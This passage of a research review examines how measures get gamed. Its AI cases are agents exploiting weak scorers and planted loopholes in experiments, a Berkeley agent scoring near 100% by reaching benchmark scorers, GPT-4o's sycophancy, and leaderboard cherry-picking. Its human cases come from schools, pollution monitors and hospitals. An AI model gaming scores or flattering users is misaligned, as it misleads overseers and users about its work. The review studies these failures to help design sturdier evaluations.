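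Huang and colleagues deliberately gave the tasks scorers with weaknesses, so 30.5% does not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary use. The comparison between the two kinds of task is more informative, since the narrow tasks had weak scorers too. The type of task explained much more of the variation in cheating than the choice of model. This is worrying for social goals, because redesigning an advice service is much more like writing a report or designing an evaluation than like speeding up encryption.

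Chen and colleagues' agents couldn't reach the scorer, had explicit rules and needed approval before training. The difference between 2.4% and 30.5% can't show how much these defences helped, because the models, the tasks and the definitions of cheating also differed.

In the 51 runs where Huang and colleagues could identify when gaming began, it started a median of 71% of the way through. In about half of these runs, it began just after the agent noticed something such as exposed answers or a lenient rule. An evaluator who watches only the beginning of a run, or reads only the final report, could miss the change. Huang and colleagues also found that agents told to get a gamed result past automated reviewers succeeded more often when they received detailed feedback on their rejections. They mainly recommend keeping the measures outside the agent's control and testing its claims on evidence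 it didn't produce.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of unreliable monitors by planting loopholes and using software to record every time a model used one. They gave twelve models a set of text games and a file system that contained, for example, a hidden solution or a program with a bug. The models used the planted loopholes in 17.2% of runs on average, and individual models ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%.

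Models generally cheated more in harder games. Bowkis and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. A city that demands a score no honest redesign can reach may therefore encourage its agent to cheat. Roth and colleagues found that telling models not to cheat reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

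Whether a model exploited one loophole poorly predicted whether it exploited another. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution, but it exploited a planted bug in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 opened hidden solutions in 10% of runs and read its opponent's secret instructions in 60%. An agent that passes a test with one loophole may still exploit others, so tests for gaming need to be as varied as the measures themselves.

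### A hidden measure for an agent that writes tests

Hidden measures can also help when an agent designs an evaluation. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent from Meta to write difficult tests for other AI systems. The agent saw two models' scores on each version and tried to lower them.

The easiest way to do this is to set impossible questions. The researchers therefore required a reference solution that earned at least 90% of the marks, and used five automated judges to assess qualities such as correctness and usefulness. The agent could also write questions that happened to defeat only those two models. To detect that, they tested each version on an outside model whose results the agent never saw, and tested the best version on a stronger outside model, Claude Opus 5.

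The table shows scores on two tests, where a lower score means a harder test. The agent chose one test by itself, and a person gave it detailed instructions and source material for the other.

| Model that took the test | Agent's own choice | Detailed human direction |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (visible) | 90 | 43.5 |
| Muse Glimmer (visible) | 84 | 51.2 |
| Nemotron (hidden) | 80 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 (hidden) | 98 | 65.9 |

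The directed test was harder for the hidden models too, not just for the two the agent was trying to defeat. Opus 5 still did much better than the others. It may be more capable, or some of the questions may have relied on weaknesses of the Muse models. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The hidden models provided an independent check on the questions' difficulty, but not on whether they were worth asking. The five automated judges assessed that, and all of them were Muse Spark 1.1, the model that had written the test, so the measure of quality had no independent check.

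### Success on faults that have benchmarks

All these experiments depend on someone having written a usable test, and the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues have none. They object that an agent could perform well where faults can be measured and still produce persuasive but mistaken work on fuzzy tasks. The agent needn't intend this. If it learns from human approval, training will remove only the errors that reviewers notice.

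Chen and colleagues accept much of this. They chose faults that public benchmarks already measure, partly so that they could judge fixes by benchmark scores rather than rely on a fallible reviewer. They warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research, and that even their audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use.

Choosing benchmarks still requires human judgement. People decided which ten faults to study and what counted as the same mechanism. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 of a model's responses to check that it measured the right thing. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even tasks that look easy to grade involve many decisions like these. If the researchers misunderstood what makes a model deceptive, the visible benchmarks, the hidden one and the audit could all reflect the same misunderstanding.

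The experiments are evidence against a weaker version of the objection, that agents will only learn to pass the tests they can see. When agents had several visible benchmarks, their methods also worked on new scenarios, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the researchers could score these new tests too. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with generalisation from what people can check to what they can't, and an experiment that relies on scoring can't test that directly.

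How serious this is for a social goal depends on whether later results would expose a mistake. They do in most fields, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because a dangerous system might cause a catastrophe before anyone noticed the error. The city can rely on it for part of its goal. If the agent's redesign doesn't get people their money, bank records will show it within months, and the city can go back to the old service. But no record will settle whether residents felt that the service treated them decently, or whether staff still feel free to overrule the agent. On those questions, all the city's measures, including a hidden one, could agree and still share a mistake that no outside result would reveal.

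## Observations of deployed AI systems and public leaderboards

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after the results on nearly all its measures had been good. It had to withdraw the update within days. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI gave its account in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, a few days later, the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

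### A chatbot update that users liked

OpenAI trains its chatbots by reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published no experiment separating their effects, so the thumbs data may be only part of the cause.

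Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour.

| Evidence | Result | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | Fixed sets of test questions, none of them tracking sycophancy |
| A/B test | Good | A small group of users: their thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage |
| Expert testers | Some felt the model was "slightly off" | Staff who spent a long time talking to the model |

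The A/B test included several measures, but they all recorded how the same people reacted to an answer soon after reading it, so a flattering answer could raise all of them at once. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also used in training, so the A/B test partly repeated a development measure. The offline evaluations came from a different source, but they could not detect this fault. More measures of either kind would probably have agreed with the ones OpenAI already had.

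Only the expert testers noticed a problem, and their warning was vague. They were more worried about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the positive numbers and launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it. It has since called this the wrong decision. However, it doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. If they object to half of all updates, an objection carries little information, and overruling this one may have been reasonable at the time.

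OpenAI now promises to block a launch over behaviour problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. In effect, a model must now satisfy the testers, whose judgement could previously be outweighed by good scores elsewhere. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it recurs. They won't catch a different fault that users also enjoy, but a veto for the testers might.

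### What people click on and what they say they want

Pressing a thumbs-up button is at least a deliberate judgement, whereas social media platforms rely mostly on behaviour. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, reposting, or lingering on a post for two minutes. All ten record what holds a user's attention, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

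In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking of posts with users' own ratings, which were collected separately. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten posts that the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. The participants then rated all the posts in random order, and were asked, among other things, whether they wanted to see posts like these when they used Twitter.

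| Outcome | Algorithm's posts compared with most recent posts (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such posts (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts (political posts only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm succeeded on engagement, since people spent more time on the site. But when asked, people preferred the algorithm's selection only slightly overall, and for political posts they preferred the chronological list. The average over all posts would not have shown that difference. A second measure may therefore have to be broken down by type of case before it reveals a problem with the first.

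Stated preferences also have a weakness. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty posts for each person by how much that person said they wanted to see them. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they contained fewer posts from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without such hostility, the hostility fell sharply and readers still saw posts from the other side. Combining stated preferences with a measure of hostility therefore gave the best result.

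The audit looked at one moment in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Nobody had yet optimised for the survey question. If a platform started ranking posts by stated preference, people who write posts would learn what gets a "yes", and the survey could lose some of the independence that made it useful here.

### A leaderboard that ranks models by votes

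Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, turns human approval into a public ranking of language models. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores on a scale like that of chess ratings. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests, and a model 11 points ahead should win about 52%. Visitors write new requests every day, so in principle no developer can prepare for the exact test.

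Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of two million contests and found that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. The researchers traced 27 private versions tested between January and March 2025 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten to Google, but found none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

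A developer who keeps the best of many noisy scores will overrate the winner. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect but reported inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary, and estimates the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

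The researchers also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes the higher score benefits from that noise. Margins of about 21 points either way imply a standard error of nearly 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would on average score a little over 20 points too high. The error shrinks as votes accumulate, which is why LMArena's estimate is smaller.

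LMArena's main defence is that votes collected after a model's release gradually remove the bias. If a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena has promised to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in. Collecting new votes is a good remedy for luck because it scores the winning version again on fresh cases.

Collecting new votes doesn't help against a model built to please voters, because the votes would only confirm that voters like it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a statement from LMArena about the version of Llama 4 that Meta had entered. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

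LMArena argues that helping developers find the version people prefer is good, and that any large gain must come from a better model. This is right if models that win more votes are also more useful. Singh and colleagues tested this by training a small model on three data mixtures containing increasing amounts of data from Arena contests. They then measured how often it beat a rival model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena visitors, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

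| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while academic knowledge, measured by MMLU, stayed flat or fell slightly. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the gain doesn't carry over directly to the leaderboard. ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for models trained on this kind of data. MMLU is also an odd comparison, since a chatbot can become much more helpful without learning any new facts. The experiment shows that a developer with Arena data can prepare a model for Arena-style requests, but it doesn't show whether the model got better for other users.

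Such preparation is possible partly because the requests repeat. Of the requests that Cohere's models received from the Arena in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. A test that changes daily can therefore still be fairly predictable, and the companies whose models appear most often see the most requests. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data.

Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address the cherry-picking. He argues that letting developers quietly withdraw their weaker versions encourages them to game the site and hides how reliably they build good models. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to a few private versions, such as three at a time. Publishing every score seems the more valuable change, because readers who know that a score is the best of 27 can take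 that into account.

### Contests where hidden tests held up

Hidden test data have a better record than human approval, at least in older contests. Kaggle, which runs machine-learning competitions, ranks contestants on a public leaderboard during the contest, so information leaked through this feedback should in theory make the test less reliable. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

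In practice the leakage rarely did much harm. Kaggle also holds back a second set of cases for the final ranking, and *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little overfitting by comparing scores on the two sets. Some of the same researchers had earlier collected new images for ImageNet, a standard and widely reused image-recognition test, and the models' ranking hardly changed. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that both results deeply surprised its authors.

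Part of the explanation may be that many of these tests have a large number of possible answers, which in theory makes them harder to overfit. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines a more automated search, in which a program tries many settings for a model and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Past a certain point, this can pick settings that do worse on new data. The study found no such effect in about 60% of searches and at least some in the other 40%. Scoring each setting on repeated, varied splits of the data reduced the effect considerably.

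### Coding tests and the agents that take them

Recent evidence from coding benchmarks is much worse. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. The model gets a bug description and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its own fix works. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024, and developers widely used it to compare their models.

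OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, usually because the hidden tests required something the problem description didn't mention. One test, for example, rejected any repair that didn't contain a function called "get_annotation". The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark. If no honest repair could pass them, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

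Some models passed these problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning included details from the release notes of the software it was repairing. To see how common such prior knowledge was, OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions, and Gemini could do so when given only a problem's reference number. The tests were hidden while a model worked, but the repairs had been on the public internet for years, and the models had learned from them in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

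OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The pass rate of leading models on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, then estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass, while others had tests so strict that a model could pass only by guessing or remembering an unstated requirement. The score therefore contained errors in both directions, and nobody could have worked out their size from the score alone.

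Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to look for weaknesses in the software that runs and scores eight well-known benchmarks. It scored about 100% on six of them without solving any tasks. The researchers blame poor isolation between the agent and the scorer. Because they designed the agent to cheat, the result shows how easy cheating can be, but not how often ordinary agents do it. The controlled tests found that ordinary agents also cheat, and Buntz mentions earlier tests by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, in which models gamed every run of certain tasks where they could see the scoring code.

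### Why the old and new results differ

The Kaggle studies compared public and private scores, which reveals whether contestants fitted their models to particular test cases. Both sets of cases use the same measure, so a flaw in the measure would raise both scores and leave no gap. In the coding audits, engineers looked for flaws in the measure by reading the problems and the tests. Some Kaggle contests quite possibly had similar flaws that nobody looked for.

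The older contests also protected their answers better. A typical contestant sent in a file of predictions and got back a score, while the answers stayed on Kaggle's computers. In a modern benchmark, an agent may run its own code in the same environment as the scorer, and its training data may contain the answers. None of the theory about reusing hidden tests covers these cases, because it assumes that contestants learn about the answers only through their scores.

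The contestants also differed from AI agents. People enter a limited number of times and risk disqualification if they attack the website, but neither restraint applies to an agent unless its developer builds in an equivalent.

For the imaginary city, the good record of hidden test cases on Kaggle supports only the kind of check that a survey in a new district would provide. To find out whether the satisfaction survey rewards the wrong thing, someone would have to examine individual cases by hand, as OpenAI's engineers did. Both audits found faults that earlier checks had missed, so one review before the agent starts is unlikely to be enough.

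### Who can see the questions

Even when a benchmark's answers are kept off the internet, it matters who holds them. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI wrote to test leading models. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI can see the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch AI keeps as a holdout.

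Many of the mathematicians who wrote the benchmark's problems didn't know that OpenAI had funded it. They had agreed to keep their work confidential, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most believed that only Epoch AI would use it. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced a record score for its o3 model. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the institute should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership.

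OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems. When Epoch AI mentioned this in the discussion of the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a reader urged it to get the promise in writing. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the promise, but outsiders had no way to check. A company can also benefit from seeing the questions without training on them, for instance by using them to decide which version of a model to keep.

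The holdout was meant to solve this, because a model that did much better on the problems OpenAI could see than on the 50 it couldn't would give people grounds for suspicion. But Epoch AI was still developing the holdout when OpenAI announced the o3 result, so it couldn't yet use the holdout to verify the score. A set of 50 problems could also easily miss a modest advantage from having seen the other 250. If a model can solve a quarter of such problems, its score on 50 of them will often be off by as much as 12 percentage points through chance alone.

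## Field evidence from schools, hospitals and pollution control

Schools, hospitals and pollution agencies used second tests, surprise inspections and broad scorecards long before anyone scored an AI agent. The people they measure have jobs or money at stake, and they learn how the score works and adapt to it. These institutions also have social goals, such as teaching children to read and keeping the air safe to breathe. Researchers who study gaming usually look for a second measure that the scored people had little reason or ability to influence, and check whether it changes in the same way as the score.

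### State tests and audit tests in American schools

In the 1990s, several American states began to reward or punish schools for their results on state tests. Researchers could check those results against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that only a sample of pupils take. They call this audit testing. NAEP works much like a held-out measure. Teachers know about it but have little reason to prepare for it, because it produces no scores for individual schools.

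Kentucky's state test, KIRIS, determined which schools earned bonuses. White (1997), in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, reported gains in every subject area in elementary, middle and high schools. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron checked whether those gains were real. Fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years on KIRIS but hardly changed on NAEP, a national test. In mathematics, scores rose on both tests, but the gains were roughly four times as large on KIRIS.

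Kentucky's teachers had a similar view. In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, they attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Education Week (1998) reported that researchers reviewing the test were recommending changes that would delay teachers' bonuses by at least two years.

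Texas reported such large gains on its own test, the TAAS, that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared them with the state's gains on NAEP, a national test. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the TAAS, depending on the racial group, but by only about 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP, which was about as much as in the rest of the country. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas's NAEP gains were well above the national trend, but still smaller than its TAAS gains.

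Results on the two tests differed most on fairness. On NAEP, the reading gap between black and white pupils in Texas was one standard deviation and had grown slightly, while on the state test it had shrunk to about half that size. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have coached harder for the state test, and that the test may have been too easy for the strongest pupils, whose scores had no room to rise. Either could narrow a fairness gap even if nobody was trying to narrow it.

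They also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. The table shows some of the correlations.

| Pair of tests | Between individual pupils | Between school averages |
|---|---|---|
| Outside science and outside mathematics | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| State mathematics and outside mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| State mathematics and state reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

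Able pupils tend to do well on any test, so the state test looked fairly sound when comparing individual pupils. But a school's average on the state test had almost no correlation with its average on the outside tests. School averages on the two state tests still agreed closely, perhaps because schools that drilled pupils for one also drilled them for the other. With 20 schools, chance alone could produce a correlation of up to about 0.4, but is unlikely to produce the 0.7 to 0.9 found between the outside tests. Klein and colleagues warn that these schools were not representative of Texas.

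The imaginary city could make the same mistake if it concluded that its satisfaction survey works because satisfied residents are more likely to have received their money. The city uses the survey to compare redesigns of the service, and a measure that distinguishes well between individuals may be useless for comparing redesigns.

The audit did not settle the argument about Texas. Another RAND team had recently praised the state's gains on NAEP itself, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the conflict. Klein and colleagues reply that the two teams studied different questions using different data. People who use an audit measure can therefore still choose the years and comparison groups.

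In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2002) used records of individual Chicago pupils from before and after a policy change. From 1996–97, pupils in three grades had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up, and schools with too few pupils at the national norm in reading went on probation. Chicago's scores on that test rose by about 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading relative to other Midwestern cities. Scores on a separate test run by the state of Illinois kept rising, but no faster than earlier trends and other cities' results would have predicted.

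Jacob then looked at individual questions. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points for basic skills and 1.7 for more complex ones. In reading, it rose by 6.7 points on the last fifth of the test and 3.6 on the first fifth, which suggests that pupils concentrated for longer. Some of the improvement was therefore real but narrow learning, and some was greater effort during the test. Teachers also cheated more, but Jacob cites an estimate that this explains very little of the gain.

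Schools also adapted in other ways. The share of pupils in special education, many of whose scores didn't count, rose from 11.6% to 13.9%. Gains in mathematics and reading were two to four times as large as those in science and social studies, which carried no penalties. This only partly fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction about unmeasured work, because scores in science and social studies rose too. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob later found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

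### When the audit test has its own faults

Schools can leave pupils out of an audit test too. After Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose on the 1998 NAEP, a critic, Richard Innes, questioned the gain because some pupils with disabilities had not taken the test. In *Impact of Exclusion Rates on NAEP 1994 to 1998 Grade 4 Reading* (1999), Wise, a researcher hired by the federal statistics agency, estimated how those pupils would have scored. He had to rely on their results on the state's own tests, the kind of measure that NAEP was supposed to check. Education Week (1999) reported that he considered the match as close as possible, while Innes rejected its basic premise.

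Until about 1995, the Illinois test was the one that mattered in Chicago, and newspapers published long comparisons of schools' results. When the city switched its attention to the Iowa test, teachers may have stopped preparing pupils for the Illinois test. That would have held down Illinois scores and made the real improvement look smaller than it was. An evaluator who retires a development measure and then uses it as an audit should expect the same problem.

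### Night lights and official growth figures

Governments calculate their own economic growth figures, and all of them benefit if growth looks high. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official figures with the light that satellites record at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows and which a statistics office can't edit. Light is a crude measure of growth, because one country may be electrifying villages while another builds offices. Martinez therefore tested whether the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, rather than whether light and reported growth matched in any single country.

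*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, a research summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, reports that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, based on data from 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. A true rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7%.

Autocracies differ from democracies in many ways, so this alone doesn't prove manipulation. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (2017), has more detail on motive. It used fewer years of data and put the overstatement at 15% to 30% in the most autocratic regimes. The excess was larger when growth was low and in the year before an election. Among poor countries that at first qualified for certain foreign aid, the excess appeared only after they had become too rich to qualify and no longer had that reason to look poor.

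It also appeared in only some parts of GDP. Autocracies seemed to overstate investment and government spending, for which outsiders have to rely on the government's own records. Exports and imports, which trading partners also count, showed no such sign. But GDP is a sum, so accurate trade figures don't stop inflated investment from raising the total. Similarly, adding bank records to the city's average would not stop the agent from inflating the other measures.

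### Inspections on a known schedule

The United States measures fine particles in the air at more than 1,200 sites. Many take readings only every sixth day because that costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily readings. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite readings to examine air pollution on the other five days.

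| Sites and periods | Pollution on monitored days compared with unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| All sites on the six-day schedule | 1.6% lower |
| The same, when the county had recently come close to the legal limit | Over 7% lower |
| The same, after recent good air | Almost no difference |
| Sites with daily monitors | No difference |
| Sites whose six-day monitor had closed | No difference |

The last two rows make it hard to explain the pattern by anything except the monitoring schedule. Few natural or economic processes repeat every six days, and the pattern was absent where nobody had a reason to produce it. Zou also found that on days when the monitors were running, local governments were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less.

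The air really was cleaner on monitored days, and polluters did not falsify anything. Zou also found no sign that they made up for it by polluting more on other days. But the readings no longer represented the whole year. If ground-level pollution followed the pattern in the satellite data and the 7% gap lasted all year, a county with a true average of 15.5 micrograms per cubic metre would report about 14.6, just under the annual limit of 15 that applied at the time.

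Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2021), in *Slippery Fish*, tested the effect of predictable inspections in a randomised trial in Chile, which bans the sale of fresh hake for a month each year to protect the stock. They varied how predictably and how often inspectors visited markets, then sent mystery shoppers to try to buy the fish. Predictable visits worked less well, as the theory of announced and unannounced tests suggests when compliance is easy. More surprisingly, very frequent visits also worked less well, because sellers used them to learn how to evade the inspectors, a form of feedback leakage. A campaign that asked consumers not to buy hake was almost as cost-effective as inspection, and sellers could not evade it by learning the inspectors' habits.

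A satellite can check pollution on days when ground monitors are off, as Resources' *Satellites Can Supplement the Clean Air Act's Land-Based Air Monitoring Network* proposes. But it passes over at about the same time each day, around 10:30 in the morning in Zou's data. If regulators penalized counties based on satellite readings, the obvious response would be to shift pollution to the afternoon.

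### Who runs the monitor

Unpredictable dates don't help if the people being measured can turn off the instrument. State and local agencies in the United States run their own air monitors, and each monitor is typically allowed to miss up to a quarter of its required readings. In September 2013, officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing huge traffic jams. A monitor on a Jersey City firehouse recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, which the EPA blamed on faulty equipment.

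Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found that over seven years, the share of readings that monitor captured fell by about a third on days when an alert forecast bad air. They then tested 1,359 monitors and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. To limit false alarms from testing so many monitors, they compared each one with its own results on randomly chosen dates and corrected for the number of tests. EPA staff suggested that agencies might innocently be servicing the equipment before pollution arrived. The researchers replied that such servicing would still have made the monitors miss the peaks.

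This was worthwhile because the EPA ignored missing days when scoring. Mu and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with readings from nearby monitors. In the suspicious locations, doing so put 23% of the missing days above the level of the annual limit. The city could likewise treat unrecorded appointments in its survey as a warning and send someone to contact a sample of those residents.

Local officials in China had an interest in reporting clean air and some control over the readings from pollution monitors. The central government took away that control by automating the monitors, on different dates in different cities. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* that reported concentrations of coarse particles immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Satellite readings showed no such jump, so the increase came from a change in reporting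 rather than dirtier air. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that the old figures had misled people about their safety.

The effect in China was about 20 times the average gap that Zou found. The countries and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the size of the difference is a reason to secure the records before addressing the schedule. It also fits the results from AI benchmarks, where the most extreme scores came from agents that could access the scorer.

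### Hospitals scored on many measures

English hospitals provide the best-known case of several measures used together. From 2001, the government gave hospitals and ambulance services up to three stars, based on a few key measures such as waiting times, as well as a longer scorecard. Managers of the worst-rated organisations risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes both large reported improvements and several kinds of gaming.

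Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Some reported many arrivals just under eight minutes and very few just over, and an inspectorate found that about a third of services had altered their recorded times. Some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside because the four-hour limit for emergency departments applied only once they came in. At one eye hospital, staff met the waiting-time limit for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which the limit did not cover, and at least 25 patients lost vision. None of the scorecard's many measures would have revealed this in time.

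Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about the four-hour limit. Using data from all 155 hospital trusts in England, they found dramatic improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of the side effects that critics had predicted. This suggests that cases like Bevan and Hood's were not the main reason for the improvement. It doesn't refute those cases, because a few trusts could have behaved badly without much effect on an average over all 155.

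Later evidence includes mortality, which is much harder to fake. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimate that the four-hour limit cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and their mortality by 14%. It also distorted medical decisions by leading doctors to admit more patients to hospital. A measure can therefore cause some gaming and still do more good than harm. It probably helped that long waits are themselves dangerous, so shortening them was close to the real goal.

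Broad scorecards have also produced null results. Premier, an American hospital alliance, ran a programme that paid bonuses for more than 30 measures of quality, most of which recorded whether staff had taken recommended steps. *Public Reporting and Pay for Performance in Hospital Quality Improvement* (Lindenauer, Remus and colleagues, 2007) found that participating hospitals improved by 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points more than others on combinations of these measures over two years. But *The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay for Performance on Patient Outcomes* (Jha, Joynt and colleagues, 2012) found no effect on deaths after six years. About 11.8% of patients at the 252 participating hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 11.7% at 3,363 others. This can happen without cheating. The recommended steps may have mattered less than people thought, in which case adding more of them would not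 have helped.

From 2004, British family doctors were paid according to an even longer list of measures, but they could exclude patients for whom a measure was unsuitable. They could easily have used this rule to drop hard cases. Doran, Fullwood and colleagues (2006), in *Pay-for-Performance Programs in Family Practices in the United Kingdom*, found that the typical practice excluded about 6% of patients, and only about 1% of practices excluded more than 15%. Some exclusions were surely proper, so most doctors seem to have passed up a lot of money they could easily have gained by excluding more patients.

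### What carries over to AI agents

People often game less than they could, and the reasons may not apply to an AI agent. One reason is that a factory loses output when it cuts production on a monitored day, so polluters in Zou's data responded mainly when their county was close to the limit. An agent that has found a trick can usually repeat it with almost no effort, so it has no reason to use it only when it is close to missing a target. The 1.6% gap is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent would game a metric.

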